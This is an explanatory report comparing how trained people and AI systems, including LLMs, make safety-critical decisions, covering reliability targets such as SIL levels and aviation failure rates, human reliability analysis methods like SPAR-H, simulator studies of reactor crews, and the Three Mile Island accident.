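# Human and Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Decisions: Capabilities, Biases and Reliability

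## What is a safety-critical decision, and how can human and machine judgement be compared on it?

A safety-critical decision is one in which an error can directly lead to death, serious injury or major environmental damage. Pilots, surgeons, train controllers and the operators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors routinely make such decisions, and software has helped make them for decades. Much of that software follows rules written by engineers. AI systems, a newer kind of software, learn most of their behaviour from data, and people now want to know whether these systems judge better or worse than trained people.

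Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, use a slightly wider definition that applies to whole industries and also counts harm to plant or property. Their examples include construction, healthcare, energy, aviation, space and transport. They searched for studies from 2011 to April 2023 in which the intended users worked with an AI system in one of these industries. Only 13 of the 481 articles they found met the criteria, so for most of that period there was very little direct evidence on how people and AI work together in safety-critical industries.

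### An alarm at night

In a hypothetical example, a control-room crew at a chemical plant has a shift supervisor, two board operators who run the process from screens, and a field operator outside. At 3:40 a.m., a high-level alarm sounds on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. One gauge shows the level at 92 per cent and rising, while a second shows a steady 60 per cent. Either the column is filling and will soon push flammable liquid into pipework meant for vapour, or the first gauge has drifted and the column is fine.

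On most nights automatic controllers keep the column steady without help. When a severe disturbance or a failed instrument breaks the assumptions behind them, as *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) describes, the plant falls back on alarms, on manual intervention by the board operators, or on a safety-instrumented system. This last is a separate set of sensors and valves that shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. The crew has to decide before that limit arrives, and its decision has five stages:

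1. Detecting the signal. Somebody has to notice this alarm among the others on the screen.
2. Diagnosing the cause, which is either a filling column or a bad gauge.
3. Choosing a response. The crew can cut the feed, send the field operator to look, shut the unit down, or wait.
4. Acting, which means closing the right valve, and closing it far enough.
5. Noticing and correcting one's own error. If the feed is off and the level still climbs, the first explanation has to go.

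The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method for analysing how operators fail at a task, has close equivalents of the first four: detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution. Its fifth function is coordination between teams. A literature review by the Commission identified nearly the same set from research in psychology and human factors. Neither treats self-correction as a separate function. A comparison with machines should do so, because an error often harms nobody if the person or machine that made it catches it within two minutes.

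A decision can go wrong in two ways. Dismissing a true alarm is an error of omission, a failure to do something needed. Closing the wrong valve or shutting down a healthy unit is an error of commission. Unnecessary shutdowns matter because stopping and restarting a plant is itself hazardous.

### Which machine?

Several kinds of system might help this crew, so "AI versus human" is too loose a comparison. Conventional automation applies a fixed rule, such as "if the level passes 95 per cent, close the feed valve", even when the gauge is wrong. A classifier is an AI system trained on many examples to sort an input into one of a fixed set of categories. Given the last hour of readings, it might output "gauge fault" with a score of 0.83, but it cannot output a cause that is missing from its categories. A large language model (LLM) takes in text, and often images, and produces an answer word by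 word. It can combine the alarm log, the maintenance notes and an operator's typed question to produce an explanation and a plan. An LLM that uses tools to carry out a task through a series of actions is called an agent.

According to *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy*, process engineers have so far used LLMs mostly outside the feedback loop, for tuning controllers, explaining faults and planning offline. The paper's design puts a reasoning model above ordinary controllers, restricts it to a bounded set of actions, and screens each action before execution. The paper raises the question of whether the model's reasoning or the restrictions around it would explain why a plant stays stable. Comparing an operator with "the AI" in such a plant means comparing the operator with the model and its restrictions together.

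### How each reaches an answer

The board operator can think hard about roughly one thing at a time. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) put the capacity of human working memory at about 10 to 50 bits per second, and point out that people cannot do two tasks at once if both need deliberate attention. Experience makes up for much of this, because an experienced operator recognises the situation and has a response ready without working it out. Bach and colleagues explain that such quick judgement serves experienced people well in simple, familiar situations, but misleads them when the explanation that comes to mind most easily is wrong. An operator who has seen forty drifting gauges and no flooded column will assume the gauge is faulty, especially when tired. But people are also physically present in the plant. The field operator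 can hear a pump labouring, and everyone on shift could be hurt if the crew gets it wrong.

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a context of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₜ, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Training on vast amounts of text, followed by further rounds of tuning, sets the numbers that produce the probabilities. The model applies the same computation to the thousandth alarm of the night as to the first, and nothing happens to it if the column floods. Its only information about tonight is what somebody typed or what a sensor or database supplied.

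In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) conclude from this mechanism that an LLM takes a random walk through likely sequences of words and forms no beliefs or models of the world. They argue that the same sampling process produces true and false sentences, and that larger models become more fluent without becoming more valid. They are right about the sampling, but it does not follow that an LLM has no model of the world. Sampling is only the last step, after the network has computed the probabilities, and a network that predicts the next line of a plant log well may have to track something very like the level in the column. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) examined five leading models on tasks involving uncertainty, risk and changing rules, and its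 title suggests that LLMs can reach good decisions in an unfamiliar way. The sceptics are still right on a narrower point, that a fluent explanation of an alarm is no evidence that anyone, or anything, has checked the gauge.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that people can monitor their own errors, while LLMs have only forced confidence. But Korteling and colleagues write that people have no inner signal to distinguish their sound reasoning from their unsound reasoning, and have poor insight into how they reached a conclusion. Both people and LLMs may therefore be weak at the fifth stage of the crew's decision.

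### Three sources of error, and the trouble with averages

Suppose twenty crews face the same alarm in a simulator, after a handover in which the outgoing supervisor complained about an unreliable gauge on a different column. If the complaint makes the crews more likely to attribute the alarm to a faulty gauge, that is a cognitive bias, a systematic shift caused by something that should not affect the judgement. If half of them shut down and half wait, with nothing in the plant to explain the difference, that is noise. If no crew knows that a technician left the second gauge isolated after maintenance, they lack knowledge, and may all reach the wrong answer even though their reasoning is sound.

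For a numerical judgement, such as how full the column is, the arithmetic is short:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance

Suppose the true level is 90 per cent and the crews' estimates average 80, with a standard deviation of 5. The mean squared error is 100 + 25 = 125, where 100 is the squared error of the average and 25 is the variance. Averaging 25 independent estimates cuts the variance from 25 to 1 but leaves the 100 unchanged. Bias and missing knowledge both contribute to the 100, but they need different remedies. Keeping the grumbling out of the handover reduces bias, while putting the maintenance record on the screen supplies the missing knowledge. An LLM's errors can be sorted the same way. It may give different answers to the same question (variance), shift with irrelevant wording (bias), or never have received the maintenance note (missing knowledge). How far it shares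 human biases has to be measured.

Accuracy is a poor measure of judgement in safety-critical decisions because it treats all errors as equal. For example, two hypothetical advisers might each assess 1,000 high-level alarms, of which 20 are real. Adviser A makes ten errors, all of them needless shutdowns. Adviser B makes five, all of them dismissals of an alarm when the column really is filling. B is more accurate, at 99.5 per cent to A's 99.0, but has missed a quarter of the emergencies. Ignoring every alarm would be 98 per cent accurate. If a missed emergency is 500 times as harmful as a needless shutdown, A's errors add up to 10 units of harm and B's to 2,500. This is one reason high-risk industries set numerical limits specifically on dangerous failures.

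The predictability of mistakes and the time available to correct them matter as well as severity. If mistakes cluster at the end of night shifts, a manager can schedule a second person for that hour, but can't plan this way for mistakes without a pattern. Patterns can also change. Bach and colleagues note that the accuracy of AI systems often changes over their life, so a figure from the acceptance test may not describe the system two years later. If the column takes 25 minutes to flood, a wrong diagnosis that becomes obvious after five minutes leaves time to act. But if a persuasive explanation stops everyone from looking further, they may discover the mistake too late.

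### From Fitts's list to AI

Psychologists were making this comparison long before there was much AI. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a research plan for American air traffic control that Fitts wrote with nine colleagues, included eleven statements about what people and the machines of the day each did better.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
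|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
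| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The group used "judgement" to mean the ability to meet a new kind of emergency by drawing on experiences that only resemble it. They thought a machine would try only as many solutions as its designer had planned. This was a fair description of conventional automation, but it fits an LLM badly. The group did warn that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build.

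Their advice on monitoring has aged better than the list. Fitts and colleagues thought that having a person watch a machine run was one of the worst arrangements available. People with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Even if the system wakes them at the moment of failure, they cannot decide well without having followed the situation beforehand. Fitts and colleagues proposed that machines should generally monitor people, for instance by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The safety-instrumented system on the column works on the same principle.

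Designers used the list to assign each task to whichever party does it better. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (the first half abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at"), object that this treats a person and a machine as interchangeable parts. Automation changes the work that remains. If software takes over the first stage of the alarm decision by filtering alarms, an operator who used to scan the trends all night, and so knew how the column had been behaving, now has to judge a message from the filter without that background. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and automation get along together, instead of who does what.

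The recipe is still in use despite the objection. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) finds the same substitution myth in current AI design tools. It also finds a monitoring paradox, in which companies automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask people to check the machine. In a forum of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making Technical Group*, one practitioner complains that AI developers treat a "level of automation" as a goal and a description of performance, when it describes only the most that the machine can do. Still, somebody has to decide whether to install the alarm filter, and "get along together" does not settle that. A designer needs to know what the person and the machine each do well, and then test them together.

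Korteling and colleagues updated the comparison for the AI of 2021. They start from Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks people find hard are often computationally simple, and vice versa. A computer can easily check whether the flows into and out of the column balance, which is a chore for an operator, but it needs an enormous amount of computation to recognise that a pump sounds wrong, which an operator can easily hear. They conclude that AI should take on calculation, statistics and the weighing of large amounts of data, where it is quick and consistent, and that people should handle unforeseen and ill-defined situations. They expected a team of people and AI to be safer if its members had different biases. They also listed interpreting human language among AI's weaknesses, but that part of their account is out of date since the arrival of LLMs.

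Korteling and colleagues argue that people will need less training in the tasks that AI does well, yet must stay good enough at them to take over when the machine fails, a tension that Dekker and Woods would recognise in this division of labour. *The generative paradox* (2026) addresses it by counting the skill that people keep or lose as one result of dividing the work. It also observes that a person may understand an AI-supported result and still be unable to reconstruct it. On that view, a trial of diagnostic software in the control room would have to run for longer than one alarm and test how operators handle the two disagreeing gauges with the software switched off, after a year of accepting its diagnoses.

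## How reliable must a decision be in a high-risk industry?

Engineers set the required reliability of a safety-critical decision separately for each hazard, working backwards from the accident they want to prevent. For the distillation column, the requirement depends on how much harm a fire there would cause, how often the level control fails, and what other protection the plant has.

### From a hazard to a number

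*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the usual method in the process industries. People who design, run and maintain the plant go through it section by section, combining each physical quantity with a guide word to identify deviations such as "more level", "no flow" or "reverse flow". For each deviation, they record the causes, consequences and existing protection. They rate the severity, from minor injuries to many deaths and the loss of the whole site, and compare the expected frequency with the highest frequency the company or the authorities will tolerate.

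Offshore oil and gas companies often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. For a single event that could cause such a loss, the limit is typically once in 100,000 years. Lundteigen admits that these thresholds are hard to set, because any figure above zero implies that some deaths are acceptable if they are rare enough.

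The rest is division:

risk reduction factor = frequency without protection ÷ tolerable frequency

In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once every 5 years, but the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, so the risk must be reduced by a factor of 2,000. One automatic safety function could achieve this if it failed no more than once in 2,000 demands. Two independent functions could also achieve it if one failed once in 100 demands and the other once in 20. A safety function's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when it is called on, and the factor by which it reduces risk is one divided by that probability.

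### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
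| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

"Low demand" means less than one demand a year on average, so it applies to the automatic shutdown on the column. The table's right-hand column is for functions that act more often or run all the time.

Under the standard, a low-demand function meets the numerical requirement for SIL 4 if its probability of dangerous failure is below 10⁻⁴, and the lowest probability anyone may claim is 10⁻⁵. Several documents get these figures wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the requirement as below 10⁻⁵, and *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the lowest claimable probability as 10⁻⁶.

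Chemical plants rarely use SIL 4 functions. IEC (2003), in the first edition of its process-industry standard IEC 61511, told designers to avoid SIL 4 wherever reasonably practicable because that performance is so hard to achieve and to maintain over a plant's life. It advised them to consider a safer process or more layers of protection instead. Railway signalling does use many SIL 4 functions, according to Lundteigen, because railways have few other systems to share the risk reduction.

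A system must do more than meet the target failure probability to qualify for a safety integrity level (SIL). Lundteigen points out that calculated failure probabilities omit some kinds of failure and rely on uncertain data, so each higher level also has stricter rules for hardware, software and working procedures. An AI adviser that missed one real alarm in 100 would have a failure probability in the SIL 1 range, but could still fail to qualify if it did not meet those rules.

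The table's two columns also matter for AI. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes systems that answer separate demands, which have a failure probability per demand, from systems that run continuously, which have a failure rate over time. Zhao also argues that when an LLM is one component of a larger system, its reliability target must follow from what the whole system, including its safeguards, has to achieve. So how accurate an LLM in the control room has to be depends on what it does there and what happens when it is wrong.

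### Layers of protection on the column

Layers of protection analysis applies this arithmetic to a particular accident. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that an overfilled column leads to a fire, that the company tolerates such a fire once in 100,000 years, and that two things can start the overfilling. The plant has an alarm for the operator and a mechanical relief valve, but no automatic shutdown yet.

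| Cause | Times per year | Chance the operator's response fails | Chance the relief valve fails | Fires per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level controller fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Outlet pump stops | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

The ordinary control system gets no credit in either row because it has failed in one and cannot drain a column without a pump in the other.

The two rows add up to 0.004 fires a year, or one in 250 years. To bring that down to the limit of 0.00001, an automatic shutdown must fail on no more than 0.00001 ÷ 0.004 = 0.0025 of demands, or one in 400, which is in the SIL 2 band. A shutdown with a probability of failure on demand of 0.002 would reduce the rate to 0.000008 fires a year, or one in 125,000 years. An analyst who looked only at the pump, the more frequent cause, would have accepted a shutdown that fails once in 300 demands, and the total fire rate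 from both causes would have exceeded the limit.

Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller and the alarm use the same gauge, and the controller fails because that gauge reads too low. The alarm then stays silent as the level rises, so the operator's chance of failing goes from 0.1 to 1. Even with the new shutdown installed, the cause in the first row would alone produce 0.00002 fires a year, twice the limit for both causes together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. IEC requires them to assess whether the layers are independent, use different technology and are physically separate.

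### How much credit an operator gets

The 0.1 for the operator is a standard planning figure. When a safety function needs a person to act, HSE treats that person as part of the safety system and typically assumes one failure in ten demands, even in a well-designed control room. A company may be able to claim one in 100, the lowest rate HSE allows, if it has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking that they work. These figures limit what a designer may claim and do not measure how often trained people actually fail.

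Claiming that an alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of ten also changes its legal and engineering status. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* (updated in 2020) allows an alarm and the operator's response to count as a low-integrity function that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. Above ten, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together become a safety-instrumented system, which must meet IEC 61511. The operator's response must then be written down, simple, obvious and always the same, and the alarm must stay on view while it is active. These requirements leave little room for the kind of judgement the night crew had to exercise over two disagreeing gauges.

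The industry therefore does not rely on one person's judgement or on ordinary software for high integrity. IEC also limits the risk reduction credited to a plant's normal control system to a factor of less than ten, unless engineers build that system to the safety standard. The same limit would apply to an AI system added to the normal controls.

### One in a billion, and one in ten thousand

Aviation starts from the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses five classes, which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) pairs with these average probabilities per flight hour:

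| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

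The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one per ten million hours for all system failures combined. Analysing all the hazards together was impractical, so the regulators assumed an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

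The requirement therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, and the FAA states that this figure is not a target for the accident rate. The FAA also does not accept the calculation as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Pilots have no equivalent of the chemical operator's 0.1, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. Manufacturers must instead verify that the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. If they can verify this, the analysis may treat the action as done; otherwise, they must change the task or the system. This all-or-nothing approach gives people more credit than the chemical industry's does, and the quality of a safety analysis that relies on it depends on the evidence about how pilots respond. The 2024 guidance follows an instruction from Congress to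 emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

Nuclear regulators set their best-known target for the whole plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommended the same figure for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones. If 400 reactors each just met the looser target, there would be a core-damage accident about once every 25 years. A plant's estimated accident rate covers all the analysed routes to core damage, including those involving operator mistakes, so nuclear analysts estimate the probability of human error in each task.

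### Requirements besides the numbers

All three industries practise defence in depth: they place several different safeguards between a fault and the people it could harm. In a chemical plant, the first layer is the normal controls, followed by alarms, automatic shutdowns and relief valves, then equipment that limits the damage, and finally evacuation of the site and the neighbourhood.

Aviation also forbids dependence on any single part. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. If the manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure, so two identical computers with the same software fault do not count as two safeguards. Hidden failures get special attention because they can disable a backup without anyone knowing. If a backup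 has a one-in-1,000 chance of being broken in this way, the part it protects may fail no more than about once per million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

Safety software must also behave the same way every time. Rabanser and colleagues cite the FAA's requirement that flight-critical software execute deterministically and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mandatory response times for reactor computers. Programmers often work under tight restrictions to achieve this. Lundteigen describes a safety controller from the engineering company ABB on which programmers may not use loops in one of the permitted languages. An LLM that chooses its words at random falls far short of this consistency, and Lundteigen gives unpredictability as one reason the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 excludes AI. That edition is still the published one, but Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a standards catalogue entry, lists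 13 November 2026 as the date when voting on a successor closes.

When something fails, the equipment should move to a safe state. IEC's rules for process plants require designers to define that state for every safety function, and the plant normally stays in it until somebody resets the system. Designers must also look for individually safe states that are dangerous in combination, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare at once. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so enough of its systems must keep working for it to land.

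Engineers must be able to trace each requirement from the hazard down to the equipment and back. In an example from Lundteigen, the requirement "trip the reactor on high pressure" leads to a specific pressure sensor, input card and valve, and engineers then test each stage against its specification. An AI system trained on data has no comparable list of requirements to check.

After start-up, staff record the failures that tests and alarms reveal, and specialists use them to recalculate each function's probability of failure. If the result is too high, the plant has to test more often or replace the equipment. Accidents also change practice across whole industries. After the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, investigators recommended both high-integrity systems to prevent tanks from overfilling and common methods for setting SILs, as HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection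 Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts.

### Safe enough, safer than before, or as safe as is reasonable

The limits described so far are absolute, meaning they apply however safe the existing system is. Comparative criteria judge a new system against the existing one. French railways have long required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. For automated driving, a German government ethics commission asked in 2017 for a "positive balance of risks", meaning less harm overall than human drivers cause. Historically, the two kinds of criteria overlap, because aviation's absolute figure began as a share of the 1960s accident rate.

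The two kinds of criterion can conflict. An older plant where the column has only the alarm and the relief valve has 0.004 fires a year. An AI adviser that halved the operator's failures would cut this to 0.002, a clear improvement but still 200 times the limit. In the modern plant, replacing the shutdown, which fails once in 500 demands, with a cheaper one that fails once in 400 would meet the limit exactly but make the plant less safe. A comparison of totals can also hide a change in who gets hurt. A driving system could reduce the total number of crashes by preventing many between cars, yet cause a few new ones involving pedestrians.

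British law adds a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Lundteigen describes three regions of risk. In the top region, risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, and in the bottom region it is low enough to need no further action. In the middle region, a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the modern plant's 0.000008 fires a year falls in the middle region, its owner must do more than meet the limit. The owner would then have to fit a separate gauge for the alarm if it costs little and would prevent a meaningful share of the remaining fires.

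## How often do trained people get such decisions wrong, and why?

Safety engineers usually assume that a trained control-room crew with adequate time and good instruments will make one wrong diagnosis in 100. On some simulator tasks with misleading instruments, half or more of the licensed crews have failed. Both figures come from human reliability analysis (HRA), the branch of safety engineering that estimates the chance that a person will fail at a defined task under stated conditions, called the human error probability. The conditions often affect this probability more than the task does.

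### An estimate for the night crew

Idaho National Laboratory developed one common method, SPAR-H, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst starts from a nominal error probability, which is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking involved, and "action" means something simple like pressing a button. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, the conditions that make failure more or less likely, and multiplies the nominal figure by a number for each. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list these values for diagnosis:

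| Factor | Adverse conditions | Favourable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate ×10; inadequate, certain failure | Extra ×0.1; far more than needed ×0.01 |
| Stress | High ×2; extreme ×5 | |
| Complexity | Moderate ×2; high ×5 | Obvious diagnosis ×0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low ×10 | High ×0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor ×5; incomplete ×20; missing ×50 | Organised by symptom ×0.5 |
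| Ergonomics (displays and controls) | Poor ×10; missing or misleading ×50 | Good ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded ×5; unfit, certain failure | |
| Work processes | Poor ×2 | Good ×0.8 |

Suppose an analyst gives the crew with the two disagreeing gauges a 2 for high stress, a 5 for high complexity and a 10 for poor ergonomics. The product is 100, and 0.01 × 100 = 1, which would make failure certain. A slightly worse display would push the "probability" above 1. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

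HEP = N × P ÷ (N × (P − 1) + 1)

HEP is the human error probability, N the nominal value and P the product of the multipliers. For the night crew this gives 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.50. The formula multiplies the odds of failure, not the probability. Multiplying the nominal odds of 1 to 99 by 100 gives 100 to 99, or nearly even. Closing the right valve afterwards adds little to the chance of error, since high stress only doubles the nominal error probability for an action, from 0.001 to 0.002.

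The correction can lower the estimated probability of failure when conditions get worse. A crew with low experience and poor displays has two adverse factors of 10, and plain multiplication gives an estimated failure probability of 1. Adding high stress triggers the correction, which lowers the estimate to 0.67.

The choice of ratings is a bigger problem. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, give anomalous readings and unexpected alarms as examples of high stress, which fits this night. But they warn analysts not to count one influence under several factors, and the disagreeing gauges explain the stress, much of the complexity and the poor ergonomics. An analyst who counted the gauges once, under ergonomics, would get 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, the same as the standard planning figure for a chemical operator.

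So the same method can give a failure rate of one in ten or one in two for the same alarm. If the operator failed on half of all demands instead of a tenth, the modern plant's rate would rise from 0.000008 fires a year to 0.00004, four times the limit. The choice of rate also affects comparisons with AI, because an adviser that is wrong 20 per cent of the time is wrong more often than an operator who fails one time in ten, but less often than one who fails half the time.

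### Where the numbers come from

Analysts estimate error probabilities mainly from expert judgement, operating records and simulators. SPAR-H depends heavily on expert judgement. Boring and Blackman trace many of its values to an older handbook, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). SPAR-H's nominal error probability of 0.01 is THERP's median for a control-room crew with 30 minutes to make a diagnosis. Its multiplier of 5 for high complexity comes from THERP's estimate for people facing six simultaneous alarms, which is five times the estimate for three.

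Where THERP had no suitable figure, SPAR-H's developers used their own judgement or borrowed from other methods. For instance, they found little evidence on unfit operators and in 1995 chose a cautious multiplier of 25. In 1999 they replaced it with a multiplier of 5 for operators with degraded fitness, and assumed that unfit operators were certain to fail. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may overlap and that multiplying them may not be the right way to combine them.

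Operating records describe real work, but they mostly capture errors that had consequences. They seldom show how many times people did the same task correctly, and an error rate can't be calculated without that count. Simulator studies count both errors and successes, but crews and simulator time are scarce. If 14 crews attempt a task and none fails, the true failure probability could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8, according to the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below 1 in 100 would take about 300 runs without a failure.

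Newer data sets include more information from each simulator run. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) describes one called HuREX, run by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. From 2017 to 2019 the institute collected 165 training records from crews in fully digital control rooms. Its analysts use recordings and plant logs to identify errors in 22 types of small task, such as reading a value or moving to the next step of a procedure. Each exercise contains many such tasks, so the data are most useful for studying routine slips. They are less useful for studying mistaken diagnoses, because an exercise may offer only one opportunity to make one. Crews in training also know that something is about to go wrong, unlike crews on a real night shift.

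The NRC's own, broader collection, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, combines nuclear records and simulator results with laboratory experiments, expert estimates and data from other industries. Its 27 tables cover subjects including fatigue, interruptions, time pressure and recovery from errors. Most of the data went into IDHEAS-ECA, the newer method that the NRC published in October 2022. Xing and colleagues write that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulators' decisions. Using the broader data means assuming that interruptions, for example, affect reactor operators much as they affect people in other jobs.

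### Predictions against real crews

The NRC's 2014 study tested HRA methods. Fourteen licensed crews worked through emergencies in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden in Norway, and 13 teams of analysts who had not seen the results predicted how the crews would do. In one scenario a tube burst inside a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The crews had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. In the ordinary version all or nearly all succeeded. When the researchers disabled the radiation readings that normally point to the leak, 7 of the 14 crews failed.

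Many of the analysts were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One team estimated a failure probability of 0.025 for a task at which every crew failed. The team had assumed that a crew would understand the situation once it entered the emergency procedures, so they left diagnosis out of the calculation. No method gave estimates that were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator cannot rely on any one method to be cautious.

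In a follow-up study with four American crews, the NRC had nine teams apply four methods to predict crew performance, and let them visit the plant and interview its trainers. The predictions improved, but teams using the same method still disagreed, and SPAR-H was among the less consistent methods. Even when two teams arrived at similar numbers, one sometimes expected the crew to misunderstand the problem while the other expected it to carry out the response badly, and these failures need different remedies. The estimate of 0.50 for the night crew is therefore a good reason to fix the gauges, but it should not be used to calculate an exact fire frequency.

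### What makes trained people fail

Bad information increases errors the most. Missing procedures and misleading displays have the largest multipliers in SPAR-H. The Halden result supports the large multiplier for displays, because the crews and their task stayed the same while the instruments got worse.

Divided attention was the problem in another Halden scenario, in which the steam generators lost their water supply. The crews had to start an emergency form of cooling called bleed and feed before the generators boiled dry. In bleed and feed, operators let hot coolant out of the reactor system and pump fresh water in. Two of the three level readings that should have prompted this step were faulty, and seven of the ten crews started too late. The screens showed the level trends throughout, but the NRC found that crews were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply and did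 not stop to question the readings. Good procedures prevent many errors, but following them can take up the attention a crew needs to notice that something is wrong.

Operators are much more likely to misjudge a situation when they have little time. In THERP, the chance of a wrong or missing diagnosis is 0.1 after 20 minutes, 0.01 after 30 and 0.001 after an hour. If the column takes 25 minutes to flood, a few minutes spent arguing about the gauges matter a great deal. SPAR-H treats the feeling of being rushed separately, as stress. Whaley and colleagues note that a little stress improves performance, and that stress is most likely to seriously harm it in situations the operators have neither experienced nor trained for.

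Fatigue makes sustained attention harder, which is a particular problem at night, when the work is mostly monitoring. The size of the effect in a control room is uncertain, as the drop in SPAR-H's multiplier from 25 to 5 suggests.

People also become fixated on their first diagnosis. Once the crew has decided that the gauge is faulty, it can take each further odd reading as more evidence of bad instruments. Psychologists have studied related biases, such as anchoring, in controlled experiments.

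### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure that had built up in the reactor's cooling system, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the electrical signal to close. No instrument directly displayed the water level over the reactor core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. Their training had stressed the danger of letting the tank fill completely, so when emergency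 pumps started automatically and sent in the water that the core needed, the operators cut the flow back.

More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first minutes, but few helped the crew tell the cause from its effects. The crew thought the problem was too much water, which matched the gauge they trusted, and they kept to that explanation for over two hours. Then a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the relief valve, and the crew closed a backup valve in the same line. By the time they had restored steady cooling, about half the core had melted. Little radiation escaped, because the containment building held.

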